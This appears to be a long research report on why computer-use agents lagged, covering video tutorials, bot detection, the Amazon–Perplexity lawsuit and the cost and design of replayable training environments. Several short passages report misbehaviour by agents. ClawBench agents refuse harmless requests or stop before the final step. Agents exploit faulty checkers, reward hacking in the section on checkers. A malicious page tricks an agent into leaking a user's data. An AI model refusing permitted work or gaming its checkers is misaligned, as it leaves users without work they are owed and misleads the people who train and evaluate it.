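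Selecting a short piece of video was essential. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent the sequence from an entire video, its success rate was 45.8%, slightly lower than with no video. The rate was 46.7% with transcripts alone and 44.0% with written tutorials. The extra information probably distracted the agent more than it helped.

Sun and colleagues saw the same problem with unprocessed video. Their agent has about 9 billion weights and can process images and sound. When they put tutorial videos directly into its context, its success rate on OSWorld-Verified fell from 43.46% to 38.71%, or about 18 fewer tasks. The videos were short and shown at one frame per second, so a lack of space in the context window was unlikely to be the cause.

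The VEX method turns a tutorial video into written instructions. The agent attempts the task, and the system joins the screenshots into a video with a computer voice describing each action. The agent watches this video and scores itself from 0 to 9. If the score is below 7, the system resets the computer, and the agent watches a tutorial, writes instructions for itself and tries again, up to three attempts in all.

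To train the agent to write useful instructions, Sun and colleagues used recordings of people doing similar tasks. The agent watched a tutorial and wrote nine versions of its instructions. Each version earned a reward according to how likely it made the person's actual actions:

r = (1/T) × Σ log π(aₜ | task, screens so far, earlier actions, instructions)

Here T is the number of steps in the recording, aₜ is the person's action at step t, and π is the probability the agent gives that action. Instructions that helped the agent predict the person's actions therefore became more likely, without anyone having to grade the instructions.

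The full method completed 49.99% of OSWorld-Verified's tasks, compared with 41.15% for the Qwen model the agent was built on. Tutorials accounted for part of the gain, since an earlier version of the agent with the same scoring and three attempts, but no tutorials, completed 45.65%. The full method's result fell to 46.42% when the instructions came from silent versions of the videos. Presenters often explain things aloud that the picture doesn't make clear.

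Tutorials helped a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, much less. It completed 61.69% of the tasks normally and 67.72% when it could score its own attempts and try again. With tutorials added to this second setup, it completed 67.38% when Gemini wrote the instructions, about one task fewer, and 68.67% when the smaller model wrote them, about four more. On another set of tasks, from CUA-Gym, tutorials added two to three percentage points. Sun and colleagues report a relative improvement of 10% for Gemini, but on OSWorld most of it came from checking and repeating the work. Gemini may already have learned much of what these tutorials teach.

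### Questions about long videos

METR found only a weak relationship between a video's length and how well models answer questions about it, which suggests that long video isn't too much for models in general. On the Video-MME test, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, the score wouldn't fall below 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. On LVBench, another test, length barely affected the results.

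Most of a long video may be irrelevant to any one question, so METR also tested whether the length of the relevant parts affected success. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the parts a viewer needs. The success rate fell by an estimated 0.9 percentage points each time the length of those parts doubled, a result consistent with no effect. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning, because the question stays about the same length.

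These tests are a poor model of computer use because an agent that works for an hour has to make hundreds of decisions, each of which can go wrong, while a question about an hour-long video may need only two or three. METR's results do suggest that having a lot of video in the context window isn't a serious obstacle in itself.

A model may not need the whole video in its context window anyway. In *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave video questions to coding agents that could process text and still pictures but not video or sound. Each agent received the video as a file. It used ordinary software to extract frames, transcribe speech and search the web, and it looked only at what seemed useful. The comparison was with models that take in video and sound directly:

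| Benchmark | Best model that takes in video directly | Best coding agent | GPT-5.4 coding agent, high effort | Same agent without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGAIA | 66.1% | 75.0% | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| VideoZeroBench | 17.8% | 27.6% | 27.2% | 19.0% |
| LVOmniBench | 69.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 41.0% |
| SocialOmni, level 1 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% |

The coding agents also used far fewer tokens on average across the four tests. But the OmniGAIA results are weak evidence about watching video, since the agent did slightly better there without pictures. One question shows a surfing town in British Columbia and asks how far boats must stay from killer whales nearby. Once the agent has recognised the town, it only has to search for the regulations. VideoZeroBench is better evidence, because the agent's score there fell sharply when it couldn't look at frames.

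The models that process video directly did better on LVOmniBench and the first level of SocialOmni. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to questions that depend on precise timing or on matching sound to pictures. They used only about 100 questions from each benchmark, so the 11-point gap on LVOmniBench could be partly due to chance.

Google has since built a similar approach, which it calls agentic mode, into Gemini. The model selects which parts of the transcript, sound and pictures to load. For long videos, this uses up to 88% fewer tokens and improves answer quality by about 7%. An hour of video that would have taken a million tokens might take as few as 120,000.

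### Tasks that need continuous video

Most office software, such as forms, spreadsheets and email programs, changes mainly when somebody clicks or types, so a screenshot after each action or group of actions contains nearly everything the agent needs. If a page is slow to load, the agent can wait and take another screenshot.

A few kinds of work do need many frames, but only from a short period, and the agent can discard them afterwards. One is work with information that appears only briefly, such as a message that vanishes after two seconds. The agent that Humphreys and colleagues trained in 2022 missed some of the button presses it had to repeat for this reason. Another is video editing, which can depend on the exact frame in which a scene changes. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* lists such split-second changes among the uses of the agentic mode, which can examine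 a short stretch at a higher frame rate.

Continuous video is hardest to replace when the agent has to correct an action while carrying it out, such as when drawing a curve, rotating a 3D model, playing a fast game or steering a car. A screenshot taken after the movement comes too late, and a model that writes out its reasoning before every action is too slow. FDM-1's efficient video processing and quick responses should help most with these tasks. Even then, the agent may need only the last few seconds of video, unless it has to remember much earlier events.

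Most of the tasks on which agents fell behind in 2024 and 2025 were ordinary ones, such as deleting cookies or making text bold on a slide. They took a person a couple of minutes, and their screenshots fit easily into the context window.

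## Bot detection and other limits of live websites, 2025 and 2026

The third cause Patel lists is that live websites detect and block automated visitors. Blocking sometimes interrupts an agent's training, lowers its test scores for reasons unrelated to skill, or stops it from finishing jobs it could otherwise do for users. Blocking explains only part of the lag, however, because agents were also weak on software that doesn't block them.

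### How websites recognise automated visitors

Websites usually combine several kinds of evidence of automation. One is the network address, since a request from a data centre looks more suspicious than one from a home connection. Another is the browser. Every request includes a description of it, and scripts on the page can read further details, including a property that is true when a program controls the browser. A third is behaviour. In ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues found that agents typed unnaturally and lacked normal mouse movements. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds the timing of an agent's traffic, which can also help to tell one agent from another. If the evidence is inconclusive, a site can set a challenge such as a CAPTCHA.

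Site owners have good reasons for these checks. Some bots try stolen passwords on one account after another, and others copy content in bulk. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that heavy automated traffic can also slow a site down for human visitors. Even a legitimate agent can be a security risk, because a malicious page may trick it into revealing its user's private information.

Many website owners don't want to block every bot. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), an owner may want to keep out crawlers that collect training data but admit some agents that act for users. That requires telling the two apart, which is harder than detecting a bot.

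### How often websites block them

In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent automated browsers to the home pages of the 10,000 most popular websites. They used Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window, from a data centre in Nuremberg. Of the sites, 15.2% refused Chromium without a window, which identifies itself as such, and about 7% refused each of the other three set-ups. More than a fifth of the sites never responded properly to anyone, so the rates among working sites were about 21% and 10%.

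The researchers attribute 82% of the refusals to bot detection and the rest to causes such as regional restrictions. Far more sites check for bots than block them. On 46% of the sites with usable data, scripts looked for traces that only automated browsers leave.

Refusals depended mainly on which company delivers the site. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for other companies' websites, handles about 40% of the address records the researchers could trace for the million most popular sites. Of the sites behind Cloudflare, 37% refused at least one of the four browsers, compared with 26% for its competitor Akamai and 5% for Google. Cloudflare turns bot detection on by default for customers on its free plans and offers a one-click setting to block AI bots. Many small sites therefore probably block agents without their owners having considered them.

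These figures are only a rough guide to what an agent encounters. The data-centre address probably made refusals more common. But the browsers opened only home pages, and *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) notes that CAPTCHAs are common on ticketing, shopping and login pages.

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) measured how often websites blocked agents during tasks. They ran two versions of a small agent on Online-Mind2Web, a test of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and didn't try to get past any bot checks. They classed a site as blocked if at least half of the attempts there ended with the agent reporting a barrier such as a CAPTCHA or denied access. Nine sites, accounting for 20 tasks in total, met this rule, including Google Shopping, Target and Kaggle. On WebVoyager, an older test covering 15 sites, Cambridge Dictionary stopped 93% of attempts and no other site stopped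 more than 2.4%.

Blocking affected about 7% of the tasks in each test, which leaves most of the web open to an agent that makes a single visit.

### Practice on live websites

Training is harder because reinforcement learning needs many attempts at the same task. Pham-Dinh and colleagues noticed that bot checks increased with the number of requests from one address, so on Online-Mind2Web they ran one attempt at a time on each site and waited two minutes before the next. At that pace, a thousand attempts on one shop would require about 33 hours of waiting.

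Blocked attempts also distort what the model learns. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task, and four would succeed if the site didn't block them. A simple training scheme gives each success a reward of 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the average, so each success gets a signal of +0.5. If the site blocks two of those four, the average falls to 0.25 and the blocked attempts get −0.25, as if the agent had made a mistake. If the site blocks all eight, every signal is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

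Training on live sites is still possible. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 412 successful attempts by a larger model, then let it practise about 2,200 tasks on real websites. These tasks came from a pool of 292,000, narrowed partly by removing unstable and little-used sites. The software retries pages that fail to load and records whether the website or the agent caused a failure.

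The researchers couldn't access the websites' databases, so they had GPT-4.1 judge the attempts from the screenshots and the record of actions. A typical training run needed 43,200 calls to this judge, or about 20 per task, and cost about $545. The finished agent completed 67.0% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks, making it competitive with much larger commercial systems.

This result counts against the strongest version of Patel's argument. A developer doesn't have to send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout if a few attempts on each of many websites teach the same skills. But Online-Mind2Web mostly tests whether an agent can find things, and practising purchases would be much harder.

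Even a site that welcomed agents would be an awkward place to train them:

- **Pages change.** Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, rechecked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023. They found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.
- **Actions have consequences.** Like purchases, job applications and messages to strangers are hard to take back, so developers would have to block the last request of each task, as Zhang and colleagues do.
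- **Many tasks need an account.** Some sites ask for a code sent to a phone or for a government ID, and Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with such requirements. Attempts that share one account can also interfere with each other, for example by filling the same shopping basket.
- **The terms of use may forbid automation.** A developer who ignores them risks losing the account or ending up in court.

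Developers can avoid all of these problems by building their own copies of websites, although that takes a lot of work.

### What tests on live websites measure

An agent may fail a task on a live website because it lacks the skill or because the site blocks it. Xue and colleagues tried to separate these causes by excluding websites with strong bot protection from Online-Mind2Web. They also had people review every attempt.

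Operator still completed only 61.3% of the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56.3%, and four other agents between 28% and 31%. Most of Operator's errors were unrelated to bot detection, since 58% involved filters or sorting, such as applying the wrong price range, and another 20% were navigation errors.

Operator's 87% score on WebVoyager had made web agents look much more capable, mostly because that test was easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

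Removing blocked sites hardly changed the Online-Mind2Web score of the small agent that Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested. It completed 25.7% of all 300 tasks and 26.1% of the 280 on sites that didn't block it. Completing all 20 of the others would have raised its score only to about 31%. Its WebVoyager score rose from 60.3% to 69.2% when the researchers removed 107 tasks, but only 43 of those were on the site that blocked it. Earlier researchers had already classed most of the other 64 as impossible.

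ClawBench scores mix access and skill much more. The tasks include purchases, bookings and applications, and a run usually fails if an outside barrier stops the agent. The best of the eight models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed only 33.3% of the tasks, far below its results on OSWorld and WebArena. Zhang and colleagues also report that some agents refused harmless requests or stopped before the last step. All eight models used the same browser software on the same sites, but their scores ranged from 3.3% to 33.3%. Blocking alone is unlikely to produce such a large spread, although a model that behaves less like a person may trigger more checks.

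Results from live tests are also hard to compare over time. The best Online-Mind2Web score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (October 2025) was 42.3%, well below Operator's score that spring. Differences in the agents' supporting software, the scoring and the websites themselves could all have contributed to the gap.

By 2026 the best agents could complete nearly all the tasks in this test. *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs* (Batra, 2026) reports that the web agent Navigator n1.5 scored about 97%, with human reviewers finding eight failures in 300 tasks. The tasks had changed somewhat since 2025, so the comparison with Operator isn't exact. Still, the agents had become better at using websites. It is hard to attribute the improvement to more permissive websites, because bot-detection providers were tightening their defences during this period.

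### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Blocking agents that work for paying users has become a legal dispute as well as a technical one. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop for users. The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

Amazon complained that Comet didn't disclose when an agent was shopping and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to extend an anti-hacking law to something quite different.

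Amazon could point to a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. An article on Mondaq notes that no court had previously applied this reasoning to AI agents. In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from the shop. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that the judge saw strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission.

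The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. Its opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), describes how the assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling isn't a final judgment, because the appeals court had sent the case back to the district court.

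The ruling makes it harder to sue the developer of such an assistant, but it doesn't require Amazon to let the assistant in. It may not protect agents that run in a browser on the developer's own servers, because the judges relied on the user's browser being what contacts Amazon. It also offers little help with training, because no customer has asked the agent to act.

Both sides have a reasonable case. A shop has to deal with fraud and angry customers if an agent buys the wrong thing or leaks a password, and it can't easily check who built the agent or how carefully. Users can already ask a human assistant or a relative to shop for them, and may see no reason to treat software differently.

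Some developers expect the conflict to fade as websites offer APIs that agents can use instead of the pages. Batra doubts that most websites will ever offer one. A restaurant may publish its menu only as a photograph, and a school district may publish its purchasing plans as scanned documents. Other sites could easily offer an API but choose not to. jamiedubs (2025), in *Computers controlling web browsers*, gives Ticketmaster as an example of a site that has aggressive bot detection and lacks an API "for a reason".

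### Signed requests

Website owners who want to admit some agents and refuse others need a reliable way to identify them. The name a browser reports is easy to fake. Lists of approved network addresses are hard to maintain, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. Setting up a separate password for each agent on every website would be impractical.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a cryptographic signature instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The procedure has four steps:

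1. The agent's developer creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request. The request includes the signature, its expiry time and the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature. It can save the key for later requests.
4. The website decides whether to admit, limit or block the agent.

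A valid signature proves only that the request was signed with a key published at that address. It doesn't prove that the agent is harmless or that a user authorised the purchase, and a blocked developer can set up a new address. The system is meant for honest developers who want websites to recognise them. Using it would have addressed Amazon's complaint about disclosure, but Amazon could then have used the signature to block Comet more reliably.

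The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has a working group on the idea. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the group was supposed to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but the September version was still a draft. The blog post *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI already signs Operator's requests and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel can check such signatures. Amazon therefore sells a tool for recognising agents while its retail business is in a court dispute over one of them.

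### Agents on software that doesn't block them

Bot detection was probably not the main cause of the lag. In early 2025, Operator did better on live websites than on tests with little or no bot detection. It completed 61.3% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks, which use live websites, compared with 58.1% of WebArena's, which use copied ones, and 38.1% of OSWorld's, which are mostly on the desktop. The tests differ in difficulty, and Online-Mind2Web leaves out the most heavily protected sites, so the comparison is rough, but it should still favour the desktop if bot detection was the main obstacle.

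Office programs are the clearest case. LibreOffice has no bot detection, and yet early agents completed very few of OSWorld's office tasks.

Smaller agents still struggle on websites without bot checks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues built 65 fictional websites and tested ten openly available agents on them. The agents completed 25.5% to 54.7% of the tasks. They were worst at dragging and similar gestures, where none got more than 24% right.

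As with the VSCode experiment, this does not rule out that blocking deprived agents of practice. That is plausible for shopping and booking, where agents need to learn how real checkouts respond to mistakes. It is a poor explanation for slow progress on spreadsheets and slides, because developers could let agents practise on office software in virtual machines without asking anyone's permission.

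## Building websites and software that can be replayed, 2025 and 2026

The fourth cause Patel lists is the work of building websites and applications on which agents can practise repeatedly. Patel considers it underrated. It probably explains more of the lag than bot detection does, but developers seem to have lacked tasks with reliable checks more than software they could reset.

### Grindable tasks

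In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that for agents to learn a task quickly, it must be "grindable" as well as easy to check. Developers must be able to run many attempts in parallel on a simulator that behaves the same way every time and can be reset to the same starting state. Coding meets this requirement but Amazon's checkout doesn't, which helps explain why agents learned to program faster than they learned to shop online, even though both tasks are easy to check. Developers can build copies of Slack, Gmail and other common products, but Patel thinks this currently takes too much labour to do at scale.

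The requirement exists because models learn slowly. A person who has bought things from a few online shops can usually use a new one, but a model in training may need a huge number of attempts to learn the same skill. If models learned more from each attempt, a few purchases on the live site might be enough.

Patel expects coding agents to remove this obstacle by building accurate copies of websites and software themselves, and computer use should then improve quickly. Rebuilding a whole application would also be good coding practice for the agents. Patel is less optimistic about work that can't be copied into a data centre. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to find out which decision mattered, and the outcome may take months or years.

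### Learning from repeated attempts

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning on a group of attempts subtracts the group's average from each reward. The version in *CUA-Gym* also divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, μ is the average reward and σ is the standard deviation. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a share p of the attempts pass, then μ = p and σ = √(p(1 − p)). Each pass gets a signal of √((1 − p)/p), and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

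If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when it is rare.

A hard task teaches the model something only if at least one attempt succeeds, and more attempts make that more likely. If the model succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

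| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 63.2% |

A thousand copies can therefore make a task useful for training even if the model almost never solves it. Barber and Denain heard similar rules of thumb when they interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment suppliers for Epoch AI in early 2026. Several wanted a model to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

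*Qwen-CUA* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team and the research group XLANG Lab, describes a stricter filter. The team runs eight attempts at each task and keeps the task only if at least one succeeds and at least one fails. A task with a 1% success rate would usually be dropped, so the model trains mostly on tasks it can already solve some of the time. The team repeats the selection for each new version of the model, so tasks that were too hard for one version can be included for a later one.

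The attempts should also start from the same state. Suppose eight agents take the same actions in a live online shop, but the product sells out after the fourth purchase. The first four agents get +1 and the others get −1. Such errors tend to cancel out over many groups, so training can work without replay, but the developer has to pay for more attempts to train the agent equally well.

Some methods train an agent without comparing attempts from a shared start. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, describes training an agent with a separate model that predicts how well an attempt will turn out. The training signal depends on whether the attempt does better or worse than predicted. ByteDance found that this gave higher and steadier rewards than comparing attempts within a group.

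A drawback of exact replay is that an agent can memorise which actions work from a single starting state, as OpenAI's script for Sonic the Hedgehog did with button sequences. Developers therefore need many starting states that they can restore.

### What goes into a copy

A useful copy of a website has to do much more than look like the original. The teams that built CUA-Gym and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, needed the following parts:

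1. **Interface.** The builder works out which features of the real product matter and recreates the pages, menus and buttons. Every control that a task might need has to work.
2. **Data.** An empty shop or inbox is useless. For OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab built 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, and filled them with the records of invented users. Names, dates and amounts had to agree across services, because an agent filing an expense claim may have to compare a receipt in the user's email with a bank statement.
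3. **Sessions.** Each attempt gets its own session, so one agent's purchases don't appear in another's basket. In CUA-Gym, many agents can share one running copy this way.
4. **Reset.** A programming interface lets the developer load a starting state, inspect it and restore it later. CUA-Gym's mail program can start with an empty inbox, a few urgent messages about a deadline or a large backlog, all without any change to the code.
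5. **Tasks.** Someone has to write instructions that make sense for the data and that an agent can carry out.
6. **Checkers.** A program examines the final state and decides how much of the task the agent completed. OSWorld 2.0 has an average of about 27 checkpoints per task.

The copy then needs testing. For each task, XLANG Lab had a coding agent write tests for the checker, asked two people to complete the task independently, and ran several leading agents on it to find loopholes. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. Language models could propose tasks much faster, but their proposals often had unrealistic files, combined unrelated steps or failed to account for other valid solutions.

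Coding tasks need far less of this work because programmers have already done most of it. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) explains how developers produce coding tasks in bulk. (This Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) The SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and looked for those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model wrote the installation instructions. The system kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, each with a starting state and a checker.

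GitHub has no counterpart for office work. A company's Salesforce account also contains years of changes, but they are private and come without tests.

### Prices and suppliers

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies building these environments in January 2026. Nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers. Some of the companies hire developers overseas to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. A copied site often costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

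More accurate copies cost more. One person Barber and Denain interviewed said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and suppliers charge four or five times as much for exclusive use.

The tasks can therefore cost much more than the website. A copied website might support hundreds of tasks, and 300 would cost between $60,000 and $600,000. At these prices, a set as large as CUA-Gym's, which has 32,112 tasks, would cost between $6 million and $64 million. Kourabi and Patel note that a developer can reuse a copied website for later models, but the tasks stop being useful sooner because models learn to solve them.

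Running the attempts is also expensive. Mechanize, which sells training environments, estimates in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens, cost $480 at $15 per million tokens, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five training runs. At the same rate, a thousand attempts would cost $7,500 per run. Mechanize benefits when customers buy expensive tasks, and large AI companies may pay less for their own computing power, but the estimate suggests that the attempts can cost more than the task.

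Estimates of total spending vary widely. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Both could be right, because the billion-dollar figure was for planned spending and covered more kinds of environment. Either amount is small next to the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development in 2026.

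Investors expect the market to keep growing. In July 2026 Bespoke Labs raised $40 million from investors including Wing VC and insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Halluminate, which makes environments for financial work, raised $30 million in October. It has nine employees and four leading American AI companies as customers, and it told Fortune that its annualised revenue was in the mid-eight figures (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Later that month Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* as places for agents to learn real jobs.

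Some companies already own the software they want their agents to learn. Google has Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need to copy them. Kourabi and Patel add that Google has made it harder for others to collect the material needed to copy products such as Gmail.

Barber and Denain's interviewees had more trouble maintaining quality as production grew than with funding, which the leading companies could have provided earlier if money were the main obstacle. Suppliers could find good contractors without much difficulty, but they had to check that the contractors had really tested their tasks and hadn't just let a language model write them.

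### Faulty copies and checkers

Reinforcement learning trains a model to satisfy the checker, so a mistake in the checker becomes part of what the model learns. XLANG Lab gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route. If the checker checks only the places along the way, an agent can earn full credit for a driving route. Over thousands of attempts, the agent would learn that the type of route doesn't matter.

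Hard tasks are the most vulnerable to checker errors. Suppose an agent solves a task 1% of the time and the checker wrongly passes 1% of its failures. In 1,000 attempts, the checker would reward about ten successes and ten failures, so about half of the rewards would be wrong. If the agent solves the task half the time, even a checker that wrongly passes 10% of failures would reward only one failure for every ten successes.

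A checker may also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct spreadsheet because of a harmless difference in formatting. Training then makes the agent less likely to produce a good solution. XLANG Lab tries to avoid this by accepting reasonable variations, or by making the instructions stricter if there are too many to list.

Checkers that look only at the final state also can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive one with the same result, a limitation CUA-Gym acknowledges in its own checkers. For example, an agent might delete a customer's whole record and retype it when it only had to correct the telephone number.

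An agent can also learn bad habits from a copied website that is too simple. CUA-Gym's copies leave out logins, slow connections, request limits and rare server failures. An agent trained only on them has no reason to learn to wait for a page, or to check whether an order went through before submitting it again. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many developers just "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning they let an AI model write it without checking the result carefully.

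It is less clear how accurate a checker has to be. ByteDance had no code to check its agent's work on many ordinary websites, so it used the agent, UI-TARS-2, as the judge. The judge saw the text of the whole attempt and the last five screenshots. In a test on 300 attempts that people had graded, it passed many failures. Training worked anyway, and ByteDance found no serious sign that the agent had learned to fool the judge. The company's explanation is that even a failed attempt contains many correct steps, so rewarding it does some good.

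CUA-Gym instead cites an earlier project, ZeroGUI, in which mistakenly rewarding failed attempts made training unstable. Task difficulty may partly explain the disagreement, since false passes matter less when the agent often succeeds.

### Virtual machines and browser games

Developers can install real desktop software in a virtual machine and restore a saved state after every attempt, so they don't need to build a copy. ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines with Windows, Ubuntu and Android. For web tasks, it used 690 public websites and left out those that required a login.

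UI-TARS-2 was first trained on tutorials, demonstrations and its own best earlier attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on OSWorld from 43.0% to 47.5%, on AndroidWorld from 64.6% to 73.3%, and on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, from 83.7% to 88.2%. Most of the practice tasks took place in a browser, so some of what the agent learned carried over to desktop programs and phones. But the OSWorld gain is only about 17 of 369 tasks, and the agent remained well below the human baseline.

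ByteDance also trained the agent on small browser games. These meet Patel's requirement almost perfectly, since short programs read the score directly from the game and the system can restore saved states. ByteDance could also speed up or pause the game clock, which OpenAI could not do in Universe. On 15 games, with the human score set at 100, the agent's average rose from 44.3 to 59.8.

The results varied widely between games. In Infinity-Loop the score rose from 1.6 to 6.1, close to the human score of 6.6. In Free-the-key it rose only from 0 to 0.7, compared with a human score of 5.5, and in Gem-11 it fell from 84.9 to 63.9. Endless replay and exact scoring evidently weren't enough to produce large gains in every game, and ByteDance attributes some of the plateaus to the limited reasoning ability of the model it started with.

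### Websites written by coding agents

By 2026 coding agents could do much of the building that Patel describes as too labour-intensive. CUA-Gym's system used them to produce 94 copies of web applications. One agent studies the real application and writes a detailed plan, and a second writes the code. A third clicks through every button and field and reports differences from the plan, which the second agent fixes until the copy matches the plan.

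Other agents write the tasks and checkers. If a single agent prepared the solution and also wrote the checker, the checker might only test whether someone had followed the same steps. CUA-Gym therefore separates these jobs:

1. A generator agent reads the task and prepares two virtual machines, one in the starting state and the other with the task completed.
2. A discriminator agent writes the checker. It can read the task and inspect both machines, but it can't see how the generator prepared them.
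3. An orchestrator agent runs the checker on both machines. If the checker doesn't clearly tell them apart, the generator and discriminator revise their work.
4. Several language model votes remove tasks that are unclear or easy to cheat on. A strong agent then attempts the remaining tasks to confirm that they are solvable.

The result was 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, including 16 desktop programs. Earlier collections in the researchers' comparison had between 600 and 17,000 tasks. OSWorld's student annotators needed almost five hours per task. At that pace, writing 32,112 tasks would have taken roughly 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work for one person.

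The researchers trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on about a third of the tasks. They first trained both on 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning. The Qwen team later used the same approach on a much larger scale, with about 40,000 tasks and nearly 100,000 virtual processors.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| CUA-Gym, smaller model | 54.5% before, 62.1% after | 40.8% before, 44.5% after |
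| CUA-Gym, larger model | 62.2% before, 72.6% after | 54.0% before, 56.0% after |
| Qwen-CUA, compared with the general model Qwen3.7 | 73.3% and 86.2% | 46.2% and 64.2% |

The smaller CUA-Gym model's gain seems to come from practice, because after learning from Claude's attempts it scored about 53%, no better than at the start. Practice also taught the agents to combine predictable actions, such as opening a menu and choosing an item, and they finished tasks in 33% to 45% fewer steps.

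Qwen-CUA's larger gain is harder to interpret because the team also trained it on attempts by stronger models and on human demonstrations, including some in 3D design software. During the last round of reinforcement learning, the score on a separate set of tasks rose only from 0.734 to 0.770, so the other training must have contributed much of the improvement. Practice environments can also supply data for that other training, because a developer can save an agent's successful attempts and use them as demonstrations.

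The Qwen team also used replay to build long tasks. It divided workflows into phases and saved the state at the end of each phase, so the next could start from there. Developers could then write and check an hours-long task in pieces before asking an agent to do all of it.

Coding agents still can't copy an arbitrary application with the "extremely high fidelity" that Patel has in mind. For *RecreationWorld* (2026), an Alibaba team asked agents to rebuild 250 running programs and websites, then used hidden tests to compare each copy's behaviour with the original's. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 58.1% overall, but passed all the programmatic tests on only seven tasks (2.8%). Agents reproduced a screen's layout more reliably than the results of clicking on it, and a computer-use agent training on the copy depends on those results. However, a training copy only has to reproduce the features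 its tasks use, and CUA-Gym's agents had a written plan and repeated rounds of testing.

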